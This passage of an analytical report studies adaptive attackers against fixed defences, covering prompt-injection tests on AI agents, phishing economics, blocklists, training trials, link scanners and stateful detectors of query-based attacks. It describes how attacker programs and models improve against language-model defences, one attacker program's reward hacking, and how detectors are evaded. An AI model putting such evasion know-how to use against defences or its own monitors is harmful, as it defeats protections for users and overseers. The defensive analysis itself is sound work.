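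These tests probably make the models look weaker than they would be in use. An attack counted as successful if it got the model to take a harmless but irrelevant action, so the model's ability to recognise danger gave little protection. The researchers had also switched off Google's additional defences. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 cases against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it was limited to 25 queries per case.

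### Success per attempt and success per goal

The number of queries matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. In a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

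$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 150 attempts succeeds is 53%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and some goals are much harder than others. But it shows how two tests of the same model could correctly give success rates of 0.5% and 53%, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within 150 attempts.

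This calculation doesn't assume any learning, since random attempts would also succeed eventually. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group didn't become noticeably more efficient. Individuals may still have learned, because people could move to other models or harder goals, and a few skilled competitors produced many of the successes.

### What the attacker gains from feedback

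The experiments with language models also show that a search may need more feedback than whether each message was accepted or rejected. That much is enough in Lowd and Meek's problem because a linear filter has a simple structure. Language models lack that structure, and Nasr and colleagues found that yes-or-no feedback alone would make their search almost random. They gave the attacking program richer feedback, including the target's replies.

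*RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence, reports that an existing attack program scored zero against most combinations of model and defence. In those cases, the program could not use the scores to rank its attempts. *RAISED* reasonably does not count this as evidence of robustness, since an attacker with better feedback might have succeeded.

Rich feedback can mislead the attacker as well. One of Nasr's attacking programs raised its score just by repeating a phrase many times, a form of reward hacking. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to keep such tricks from inflating their results.

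Kurakin and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by remembering earlier successes, which none of the phishing experiments measured. Their agents could use a database of approaches that had worked before. The table gives success rates within 150 queries against one target, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Database of past successes | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) |
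|---|---|---|
| Empty throughout | 9% | 65% |
| Filled beforehand from attacks on an older Gemini model, then frozen | 27% | 66% |
| Empty at first, then updated after each success | 39% | 95% |

Remembering successes against the current target raised both attackers' success rates by 30 points. Remembering earlier successes against another model helped the weaker attacker but added almost nothing for the stronger one, which could apparently find those approaches by itself. Each test had 100 situations, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but a gain of 30 points is too large to be chance. All the attackers received feedback on the situation they were working on, so the experiment measures only the value of carrying lessons from one situation to the next.

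Other studies disagree about how well attacks carry over to new targets, perhaps because they reused different things. Hofer and colleagues tuned attack texts on small open models and found that the texts didn't work on GPT-5. *Climbing the Hill* instead trained a model to attack a leading commercial model. The trained model could write new attacks, and it succeeded against other models without further training. A defender who blocks every text that has worked before may therefore still leave the attacker with their most valuable tool, the model that writes new attacks.

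### From software to people

An attacker who tests a filter or a language model works under very different conditions from one who tries to persuade people:

| | Testing a spam filter | Attacking a language model | Persuading a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Almost nothing for an email to the attacker's own account | A small fee, or computing time on a downloaded copy | A few cents for a personalised email, and a recipient who may not fall for a second one |
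| Noise | Low while the filter stays the same | Moderate, since a model can respond differently to the same text, but the attacker can repeat the test | High, since most people do nothing and the attacker can't tell why |
| Delay | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours for a click, up to weeks for a payment |
| Risk of exposure | Low for one test, but higher if the provider links many similar ones | Very low on a downloaded copy, higher on a hosted model | Present in every attempt, since any recipient can report it |
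| Does the target learn or warn others? | Only if the provider retrains the filter, which then protects all its users | Usually only if the developer retrains the model or adds a defence | Yes, people can remember the attempt and warn colleagues |

Most of the conclusions about language-model defences also apply to spam filters. Attackers can run many quick, easy tests against either kind of target, and the detectors that Nasr's team defeated, like many spam filters, are classifiers trained on past examples. A useful report on a filter test would therefore include how many queries the attacker could make, what feedback they received and whether they could reuse earlier successes.

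Much less of this applies to attacks on an individual person. An attacker who sent the same accountant 320 versions of an invoice email could not expect each response to be independent of the last. The halving method fails too, because a person's answer depends on mood, workload and recent events.

An organisation is more like a software target, since it gives the attacker many chances to succeed. If each of 100 employees has an independent 3% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 95%. But if each also has an independent 3% chance of reporting the email, the chance of at least one report is also 95%, a risk the attacker doesn't face when testing a downloaded language model.

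The success rates above 90% don't apply to commercial spam filters or to people, because they come from particular benchmarks and from attackers with ample computing power and feedback. The exact 30-point gain from remembering successes doesn't carry over to phishing either, because Kurakin's agents attacked the same unchanging model in all 100 situations. A phishing campaign reaches a different person with each email, and the filter may have changed since the last one.

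## Why fixed defences lose ground

Adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that did well against known attacks, but those were mostly laboratory tests. It doesn't follow automatically that a company's spam filter or training course will fail in the same way. The argument that it will has five premises:

1. The defence stays the same during the attacker's search.
2. The attacker can observe outcomes.
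3. Some message both gets past the defence and still persuades people.
4. Finding that message costs less than it earns.
5. The defender responds more slowly than the attacker searches.

If all five hold, an attacker who keeps searching can expect the attack success rate to rise until the defender changes something. If one fails, the conclusion no longer follows, even when the other four hold:

| Premise that fails | What can happen instead |
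|---|---|
| The defence stays the same | A filter that changes every hour, for reasons unrelated to this attacker, blocks the message that worked an hour ago |
| The attacker can observe outcomes | Some messages succeed, but the attacker doesn't know which ones to send again |
| Some message passes and persuades | The messages that arrive don't persuade, and the ones that would persuade never arrive |
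| Finding it costs less than it earns | A successful message exists, but the attacker loses money looking for it and gives up |
| The defender is slower | The attacker finds the message, but the security team removes it from inboxes before it can do much harm |

A defender can respond without changing the defence. For example, a security team may leave its filter as it is and get the attacker's website taken down.

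### How well the premises hold

Email providers retrain their filters, and organisations use different ones, so a message that passes one filter might be blocked by another, or by the same filter after retraining. It is unclear how much this variety protects people, since the scam email that Heiding and colleagues reworded by hand got past every email program they tested.

Providers can also hide their filters' verdicts, but they can't hide every outcome, because attackers can see whether they achieved their goal. A fraudster who receives a payment, for example, knows that the message worked. Hiding earlier signals, such as clicks, still slows learning. With a 5% click rate, an attacker who sees clicks needs about 430 messages per template to detect that one template works twice as well as another. If one message in 1,000 leads to a payment, an attacker who sees only payments needs about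 23,500 per template, and a small attacker may never send that many.

A message can also lose its appeal as the attacker changes it to get past the filter. This is a more serious problem for a crude scam than for a message that resembles ordinary work, because it is hard to offer a fake lottery prize without mentioning a prize. A filter has to accept real invoices, shared documents and invitations, and Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. The email their human experts wrote invited students to apply for research projects, and more than half of recipients clicked it.

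Cost is a stronger objection. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an automated email costs five cents plus a minute of the attacker's time, or about 14 cents in total for an attacker on a low wage. They assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to money and that each success earns $136. If 10% of recipients click, the average email earns about 32 cents, a profit of 18 cents. If nothing got through before, a search that costs $100 pays for itself only if the attacker can send about 560 of the new emails before they stop working. A defender who can't prevent the search can therefore still make it unprofitable by blocking the emails after 300.

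The researchers think their profit estimates are probably too high, because the estimates leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They also warn that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

The premise about speed is the easiest to challenge, because recipients often report suspicious messages quickly. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied simulated phishing emails at a US financial technology company. Half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. For nine of the 17 email designs that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. With so little time, the company would probably need software to act on the reports.

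Reports also help defences that protect other people. *PhishLang* (2024) tested Google Safe Browsing, the service behind the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, on one class of evasive phishing pages. Safe Browsing initially detected 35% of them. After the researchers reported the pages it had missed, the figure rose to 73%.

Defenders can also automate their search. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to block the rest of the campaign. It produced its rules a median of 192.8 hours (about eight days) before human analysts at Japan's computer emergency response centre confirmed the sites. But this figure doesn't show whether the rules came before the first victim, and the system can't start until one phishing address is known.

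Defenders may therefore be faster than an attacker who waits hours for clicks, but are less likely to be faster than one who tries messages on test accounts first, where no recipient can see or report them.

### Content filters and scores on fixed sets

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect phishing. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the emails in their experiment. They gave it the sender, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones.

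Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18. At that rate, someone who receives 100 legitimate emails a day would get about 15 false alarms a day. A provider would have to make such a detector less strict, and more phishing would get through.

The detection rate also depends on which emails the researchers included. The set had 301 AI-written emails from a single prompt template, nine emails by human experts, and 53 everyday phishing emails from online databases. All ten of Claude's misses were everyday emails, of which it caught only 81%. Even that figure might be too high, because the researchers note that some of these emails may have been in the models' training data.

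An attacker's attempts aren't independent, and the results suggest that some approaches fail repeatedly while others often work. An attacker who kept using the researchers' template might never get through, since Claude caught all 301 of those emails, but one who switched to everyday phishing might get through about once in five attempts. Attackers who see the outcome of each attempt can learn to make that switch. The average success rate over the whole set, 2.75%, hides how much they gain by doing so. If every attempt independently had that chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 25 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

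Claude's perfect score on the 301 emails measures only how well it detects first drafts, because nobody had rewritten any of them in response to its verdicts. The test couldn't show how many revisions an attacker would need to evade detection, or whether the revised emails would still persuade people.

In *SoK*, a review of AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran ten detectors on messages produced in different ways and concluded that defences need testing across language models and methods of writing. Such tests can expose a weakness like Claude's on everyday phishing, but they don't show how a detector fares against an attacker who retries.

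### Blocklists and the delay before listing

A blocklist is a list of web addresses known to be malicious. Browsers and email filters check it before they let someone visit a site. To block a phishing site, someone has to find it, confirm what it is and add it to the list, and the update then has to reach the user's device. Victims can still visit the site until that happens.

In Oest and colleagues' data from 2018 and 2019, 62.7% of the people whose accounts attackers later misused had visited the phishing page before it was detected, about nine hours after the first visit. Browser warnings worked well once they appeared. Oest and colleagues estimated the attacks' effectiveness by comparing victims whose browsers had built-in warnings with all victims. Effectiveness fell to 72% of its earlier level within an hour of detection and 44% within two hours, and it stayed below 10% after seven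 hours.

Google has since removed one source of delay. Chrome's standard protection used to rely on a list stored on the device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) reports that the average malicious site lasted less than ten minutes. Even if Google had listed a ten-minute site the moment it appeared, a device that updated every 30 minutes would have had only a one-in-three chance of getting the update in time. Chrome now checks addresses against Google's own servers as the user visits them, though Google still has to discover a malicious site first. The company expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts.

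Blocklists can take a long time to add a phishing site. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months and checked every 30 minutes whether each site was still online. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of them, after a median of 5.8 hours and an average of 4.5 days. By the time they were listed, 83.9% of those sites had already gone offline.

The study took its addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects reports of phishing, so it doesn't count the time before someone first reported each site. Sites that disappear quickly are also less likely to be reported, which may explain why half of the sites in the study lasted more than five hours when Google's average was under ten minutes. On the other hand, the study used a downloadable version of Google's list, which may understate the protection that real-time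 checks provide.

Lee and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, against 1.9 hours for those that changed once. They conclude that changing a site's appearance helps it avoid detection. But the sites with more recorded changes may have had them because they lasted longer, since a site that lasts two hours gets only about four checks, too few to record 100 changes. They also describe an Instagram-themed campaign that changed its redirect addresses nine times in 24 hours. This is better evidence that attackers can change addresses faster than a blocklist is updated, though it doesn't show that they were reacting to a blocklist.

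A listing on one blocklist also doesn't protect people who rely on another. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that OpenPhish, another blocklist, detected phishing domains a median of 4.1 days after APWG did. For a third list, Phishunt.io, the median was 931 days.

### Staff training

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital and healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees each got about one simulated phishing email a month, from a set of ten. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. In four of the groups, people who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, which was either general or about the email they had just received, and either plain text or interactive. People in the control group who clicked saw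 only an error page.

Training reduced the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* calls this a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking, but the relative effect was larger, with the odds of a click 9.5% lower. The choice of email mattered far more than the training:

| Subject of the email | Click rate, control group | Click rates, four trained groups |
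|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two-thirds but made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email. An attacker who tried both on trained staff would see click rates of about 1% and 31%, so the attack loop would need very few messages to settle on the vacation email.

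Many employees who avoided the early emails clicked on a later one. About 10% clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end. The researchers found no significant link between clicking and how recently people had taken the organisation's annual security course.

The effect was small partly because people saw the training only if they clicked, and most of them ignored it. More than half of the visits to training pages lasted ten seconds or less, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though the people who chose to finish may have been more careful to begin with.

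Rozema and Davis ran their trial from December 2024 to April 2025 with 12,511 employees. Before receiving a simulated phishing email, one group watched lectures and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training. Among trained staff, 10.5% clicked and 9.7% reported the email. In the control group, 9.8% clicked and 8.9% reported it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Click rates again depended more on the email than on training, rising from 7.0% for the easiest email to spot to 15.0% for the hardest.

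The title of their paper is more definite than the data. The control group had only 462 people, so the difference in click rates has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. The results are also consistent with a benefit of 1.7 points, as found at UC San Diego Health. There was some sign that training helped with the hardest emails, but probably fewer than 200 people in the control group received one.

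Better training pages might do more. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Much of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the study estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because a mistake with no consequences made people bolder. Pages that urged people to report phishing, or that focused on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the increase. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other differences between the campaigns could explain part of the result.

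### What fixed defences still do

Many attackers don't adapt. A fixed filter can keep blocking an attacker who sends the same message to a million people, and a browser warning protects anyone who follows an old link to a site on its blocklist. Removing these defences because a determined attacker can get past them would let the others through. Filtering out the crudest messages also leaves staff and security teams with fewer to examine.

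A fixed filter can also make learning from recipients much more expensive. Comparing click rates of 3% and 4% takes about 5,300 delivered messages per template, so if the filter lets through only 2.75% of messages, the attacker has to send about 193,000 per template. This obstacle lasts only until the attacker finds a version that gets through reliably. If each attempt had an independent 2.75% chance, finding one that passed would take 36 attempts on average, costing less than $2 at five cents each. The added cost is therefore large only for attackers who can't test in private and have to learn by sending messages to victims.

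### Rules about appearance and rules about effect

Content filters, blocklists and most phishing training rely on recognising features of a message, such as its wording, sender or links, all of which an attacker can change. Other fixed rules limit what a message can cause. For example, a company might decide never to change a supplier's bank details on the basis of an email alone.

The difference is clearest in the chance that message $m$ leads to a loss:

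$$P(\text{loss} \mid m) = d(m) \times c(m) \times a$$

Here $d(m)$ is the chance that the message arrives, $c(m)$ is the chance that it then persuades the recipient to attempt the requested action, and $a$ is the chance that the attempt goes through. An attack loop can raise $d(m)$ and $c(m)$ by changing the message. But if a rule in the company's systems blocks the action regardless of the email's wording, $a$ is zero. The premise that some message succeeds is then false, and the rule can stay the same for years without better messages getting past it.

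This protection requires $a$ to be independent of the message. If a manager can waive the rule, a persuasive message may get the manager to do so, and the attacker can again learn which messages work. A rule about effect can also allow a harmful action if the victim meets its conditions, as in device-code phishing, where the victim approves the attacker's sign-in.

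## Defences that limit feedback or detect the search

An attack loop can't improve if the attacker doesn't know which attempts worked. Defenders can hide outcomes or add false ones, and they can look for the many similar attempts that a search produces. Both approaches can work even when each message looks innocent by itself. But shops, marketers and software developers also test and revise what they send, so these defences hinder honest people too.

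### Silent rejections and limits on attempts

A mail server that refuses a message usually returns an error code explaining why, and the hijacked computers in the Storm network passed those codes back to their operators. A server can instead accept every message and quietly quarantine the suspicious ones, which removes the easiest signal for attackers to collect. Honest senders also stop getting error messages, so a supplier whose real invoice is quarantined may not find out until the customer fails to pay.

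An attacker who owns the receiving account can still check where a test message landed. A provider could make such tests less useful by responding late. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) suggests that an image classification service that detects an attack should allow a random number of further queries before banning the account, so the attacker can't tell which query triggered the ban. A mail provider that waited an hour before moving a phishing message to the spam folder would also confuse a tester, but real recipients could read the message during that hour.

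A defence can also answer suspicious queries at random instead of rejecting them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) identifies two problems with this. The attacker may be able to work out from the pattern of answers which ones are random, and a random answer is sometimes the one the attacker wants. For example, a spam filter that answers at random could deliver a phishing email to an inbox.

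Providers can also limit how many messages each account sends. Lowd and Meek's search against spam filters took about 9,000 queries in its fastest set-up. With a limit of 100 messages a day, that search would take 90 days from one account but only one day from 90 accounts. The limit therefore helps more when accounts are harder to open. It also hinders a school writing to every parent or a new business sending its first newsletter. Providers can give established senders a higher limit, though this makes hijacked accounts more valuable to criminals.

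### False clicks from link scanners

The clicks that an attacker counts include visits by link scanners, security software that opens the links in incoming mail to inspect them.

Suppose scanners open a share $q$ of all links, whichever template the attacker used, and a recipient clicks with probability $p$. If the attacker can't tell the two apart, the share of links that appear to get a click is

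$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

If scanners open 20% of links, a template with a true click rate of 3% appears to have a rate of 22.4%, and one with a true rate of 4% appears to have a rate of 23.2%. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.8, and the variance is about five times as large. By the standard sample-size formula, telling the two templates apart takes about 43,000 messages per template, compared with 5,300 without scanners.

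| Share of links that scanners open | Messages per template to tell 3% from 4% |
|---|---|
| None | about 5,300 |
| 5% | about 13,000 |
| 20% | about 43,000 |
| 50% | about 157,000 |

An attacker who accepts an 80% chance of picking the better template needs fewer messages, but scanning slows this attacker just as much, raising the number from about 480 per template to about 3,900.

Most of this protection disappears if the attacker can recognise the scanners. An average of 20% might combine organisations that scan every link with others that scan none. An attacker who noticed that everyone at certain companies seemed to click could exclude those companies, and would then need about 6,600 messages per template. If the scanners were spread evenly but the attacker could identify and remove nine in ten of their clicks, the attacker would need about 8,400. Scanners that behave like ordinary visitors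 therefore protect people better than a larger number that are easy to recognise.

The attacker can also switch to a later signal, because scanners don't normally enter passwords or send money. Suppose one in ten people who click enters a password and one in fifty pays, whichever template they received. Comparing the templates by passwords takes about 55,000 messages per template, and comparing them by payments takes about 274,000. When scanners open 20% of links, clicks are still slightly quicker to learn from than passwords. Above about 25%, passwords are quicker, and more scanning doesn't slow the attacker further. False clicks therefore make this attacker's learning at most about ten times slower. The switch may also help the attacker, since stolen passwords are closer to the goal than clicks.

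Scanners that open links in emails create false clicks for honest senders as well as attackers. A charity may think that a fifth of its supporters read an appeal when scanners opened most of the links, and an employer running a phishing test may send staff to training for clicks they never made. Scanners can also use up links that work only once, such as those for resetting a password. They can avoid such links, but then they protect fewer messages.

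### Decoy replies

Defenders can also waste a human scammer's time by replying with software, often using a language model, that plays an interested victim and keeps the conversation going without paying. Suppose 1,000 messages bring ten real replies, two of which lead to payments, and each conversation takes half an hour. The scammer works two and a half hours per payment. If decoys add 30 convincing replies, the time per payment rises to ten hours.

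Decoys waste much less of a scammer's time when a language model also runs the scammer's side of the conversation, but they can still corrupt what the loop learns. If decoys answer every template at the same rate, they have the same effect as scanner clicks. If they mostly answer crude scams, a loop that counts replies will come to favour crude scams. The analysis by Xu and colleagues showed how much faster a learner can improve when feedback identifies its mistakes, but decoys can point to the wrong mistakes by giving false reasons for hesitating.

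As with scanner clicks, the protection weakens when the attacker counts payments. Decoy software can also mistake a genuine salesperson for a fraudster, which wastes that person's time, and it might even appear to agree to a purchase. Replying from a real employee's address confirms that the address is in use, which could attract more fraud. Separate decoy accounts avoid this problem, but they only affect attackers who write to them.

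### Closing the services where criminals test their work

Criminals who write malicious software (malware) also need feedback that doesn't alert defenders. Legitimate scanning websites run an uploaded file through many antivirus programs and share information about it with the antivirus industry, so testing new malware there helps defenders detect it. Counter-antivirus services offer the same test and promise not to share anything.

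Scan4you was one of the largest counter antivirus services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Ruslans Bondars ran it from at least 2009 until 2016, and it had at least thousands of users. One of them used it while developing Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers. Citadel's toolkit could send files to Scan4you automatically, which made testing part of the development process. At sentencing in 2018, the court put the losses at $20.5 billion, though some of the malware would presumably have done damage without the service.

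A second large service, AVCheck, closed in May 2025. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes a joint operation with the US and Finland and says Dutch police also set up a fake login page to confront and warn users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* adds that the authorities seized four domains and their server on May 27, after making undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that police at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport arrested a 33-year-old Dutch man in January 2026 on suspicion of running AVCheck. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* says he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time the service closed.

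Evidence is mixed on whether criminals move to another testing service when one closes. Trend Micro's *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted* reports that the company expected Scan4you's users to move to the one large rival still online in 2017. It saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of them had stopped using public testing services. But after AVCheck closed, eSentire's *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives* reported that criminals were shifting to several other services. eSentire gives no numbers, so its report doesn't show how many users moved. Trend Micro had data on how many checks the rival service made, but the data covered checks of web addresses, not files, and would have missed anyone who switched to a private tool.

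Closing a service can also deprive defenders of information. Scan4you stopped Trend Micro from receiving reports about the files it tested, but its checks of web addresses still reached the company's servers. Criminals often made these checks just before a campaign, so Trend Micro could block many malicious domains before anyone used them. The company watched the service for about five years before it closed. Honest users lose relatively little from a closure, though developers who want to test unreleased software without sharing it have fewer options.

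Closing testing services would probably do less against phishing messages than against malware. A malware author needs access to dozens of antivirus products, but someone testing a phishing email can open ordinary accounts with the large mail providers. Those providers are therefore in the best position to interrupt the tests.

### Filters that choose at random

Lowd and Meek's method of finding a filter's limits assumes that the same message always gets the same verdict. A randomised filter breaks that assumption by choosing at random from two or more filters for each message.

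In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) show how much this hides. They first prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a filter from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate it from its verdicts. A good learning method therefore helps both sides. Random switching leaves the attacker with an error that more data can't remove. If the first of two filters judges a share $\theta$ of messages, and the filters disagree about a share $\delta$ of all messages, the attacker's best imitation is wrong on a share

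$$\delta \times \min(\theta,\, 1-\theta)$$

The attacker's imitation error is largest when the defender uses each filter half the time. If one filter makes errors on 2% of messages and the other on 4%, they disagree on at most 6%, so the attacker's imitation is wrong on at most 3%. Switching between the filters also raises the defender's average error rate from the better filter's 2% to 3%.

In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker prepares a message that is sure to pass one of the filters. If the other filter judges it, it still passes unless the two disagree. Even if the filters disagree as often as possible, the message gets through 97% of the time:

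$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.94 = 0.97$$

Two accurate filters can't disagree often, so switching between them at random adds little protection. Vorobeychik and Li found the same pattern in tests on emails from the energy company Enron. Random switching made the attacker's imitation noticeably worse when the filters had learned from few emails, but the advantage faded as more training data made the filters more alike. Two poor filters would hide more from the attacker, but they would also misclassify more emails, so the researchers don't recommend using them.

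The best strategy nearly always took one of two forms, although Vorobeychik and Li had expected it to shift gradually towards the more accurate filter as that filter's advantage grew. The defender should use both filters equally against targeted attacks, however accurate each one is, but should usually keep to the better filter against indiscriminate attacks, which affect messages broadly and don't depend on finding one that passes. They suggest that spam tends to be indiscriminate and spear phishing (phishing aimed at particular people) targeted, but acknowledge that real attacks rarely fit either model exactly. An attack loop that tunes one template against a filter and then sends it to a million people has features of both.

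Randomness also makes each test less reliable, but an attacker can easily make up for this by repeating the test. If two filters are used equally often, a message that only one of them accepts has a 50% chance of getting through. It would pass five tests in a row only about 3% of the time, so an attacker whose message passes all five can be fairly sure that both filters accept it. Honest senders would also find a randomised filter frustrating, since it might deliver a newsletter one week and block an almost identical one the next.

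### Remembering earlier attempts

Hiding or corrupting feedback forces the attacker to make more attempts, and each one could give the attacker away. Comparing the 3% and 4% templates takes about 10,600 messages in total without scanners and about 86,000 with 20% scanning. If one recipient in a thousand reports a message, reports rise from about 11 to 86.

Stateful detection looks for such a search directly. Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed it for image classifiers, where an attacker typically submits thousands of nearly identical pictures to find a small change that causes a mistake. Their system keeps a history for each account and uses a neural network to convert every picture into a list of 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike get similar lists, even if one is rotated or brightened. The system reports an attack when a new picture's list is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar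 lists in the account's history.

The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. They ran two known attacks, both of which always succeeded eventually. One averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections, and the other 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. Both averaged one detection for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a system that compares each query with 50 earlier pictures. If each detection leads to a ban, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture. Attackers who altered each query to disguise it still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

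Chen and colleagues measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker needs because they assumed each account has a cost, such as a valid phone number or credit card. Feng and colleagues consider that assumption weak, since attackers can often create accounts cheaply. They also found that newer attacks needed only 2 to 21 accounts on average to defeat the same system. Some of those attacks had the easier goal of causing any mistake, whereas the attacks Chen's team tested aimed for a particular one.

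*Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that can compare queries from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. It takes random samples from each picture and converts them into short codes, called fingerprints, with a function that is very hard to reverse. If a new picture shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one, the service refuses to classify it. A search for a match takes about the same time however many queries the system has recorded, and the service doesn't have to keep the pictures.

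Blacklight stopped every standard attack that Feng's team tried. Its developers had estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the system to clear its memory each day. But Feng and colleagues found that attackers could use the refusals as feedback, since they reveal which queries count as too similar. When attacks adapted to the refusals, the best one against each system tested succeeded at least 99% of the time, up from nearly zero. The extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 at typical commercial prices. A detector that reveals its verdicts can therefore fail in the same way as a spam filter that does.

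### The cost in false alarms

The obvious remedy is to flag queries that are less similar to each other, but this also flags more honest users. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, the share of ordinary pictures it flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Even the 0.1% false-positive rate that Chen's team allowed would be high for email, because a provider that handled a billion legitimate messages a day would flag a million of them.

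Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how well such detectors can do. In the simplest version of their model, each query is a number, and the detector rounds it to the nearest whole number. Honest queries are usually far enough apart to round to different numbers, so the detector treats a repeated number as a sign of an attack. Let $F$ be the false-alarm rate and $w$ the chance that the attacker's change moves a query by more than half a unit. The detection rate $D$ then has a ceiling:

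$$D \le 1 - w\,(1-F)$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 90% of the attacker's queries if $w$ is 10%, and at most about 50% if $w$ is 50%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10% increases the limit in the second case only to 55%. Hooda and colleagues proved a similar limit for a more general kind of detector, and found the same pattern when they tested Blacklight and another system on large image collections.

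Larger changes between tests make an attacker's messages harder to link, but they also make the results harder to interpret. Suppose an attack loop is testing messages against a spam filter. If the attacker changes one word at a time, they can learn from the verdicts which word mattered, but the messages are easy to link. If a language model rewrites the whole message each time, the messages are harder to link, but the attacker learns only that one complete version passed and another didn't.

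Newer systems try to escape the trade-off by using more than similarity. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects each query to the earlier ones it most resembles and examines the shape of the resulting network. A search repeatedly tries variations around one point and then moves to a better one, which produces an organised tree, while honest queries form scattered groups. Feng's team's adaptive attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this system, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The false-alarm rate was 0.04%. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker could switch accounts at almost no cost.

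*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds the order of queries to stateful detection. The system first collects similar queries, using secret random numbers to make its measure of similarity harder to discover. It then checks whether the classifier's confidence follows a trend from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift. This can help distinguish an attack from harmless streams of similar images, such as those from a security camera, which nobody adjusts in response to the classifier.

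The paper reports a detection rate of up to 1.00 with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.06. It defines these rates in two ways, so a separate test on whole sequences of small pictures is easier to interpret. The harmless sequences in that test included camera footage and repeated copies of a picture with random noise.

| System | Attack sequences flagged, out of 100 | Harmless sequences flagged, out of 300 |
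|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 197 |
| Blacklight, adjusted for accuracy | 53 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the harmless sequences were deliberately repetitive, so Blacklight would cause far fewer false alarms in ordinary use. The test still shows how much the order of queries can add to detection.

The evidence that the new system stops adaptive attackers is weaker. Two versions of the adaptive attack from Feng's team never succeeded against the system's first stage within 50,000 queries. But on small pictures, they never succeeded against Blacklight either, although Feng's team had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two methods. The attacks may have been weaker in the new test, or the conditions may have differed, so the zero success rate doesn't show how well the system would do against a determined attacker.

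### Linking related emails and accounts

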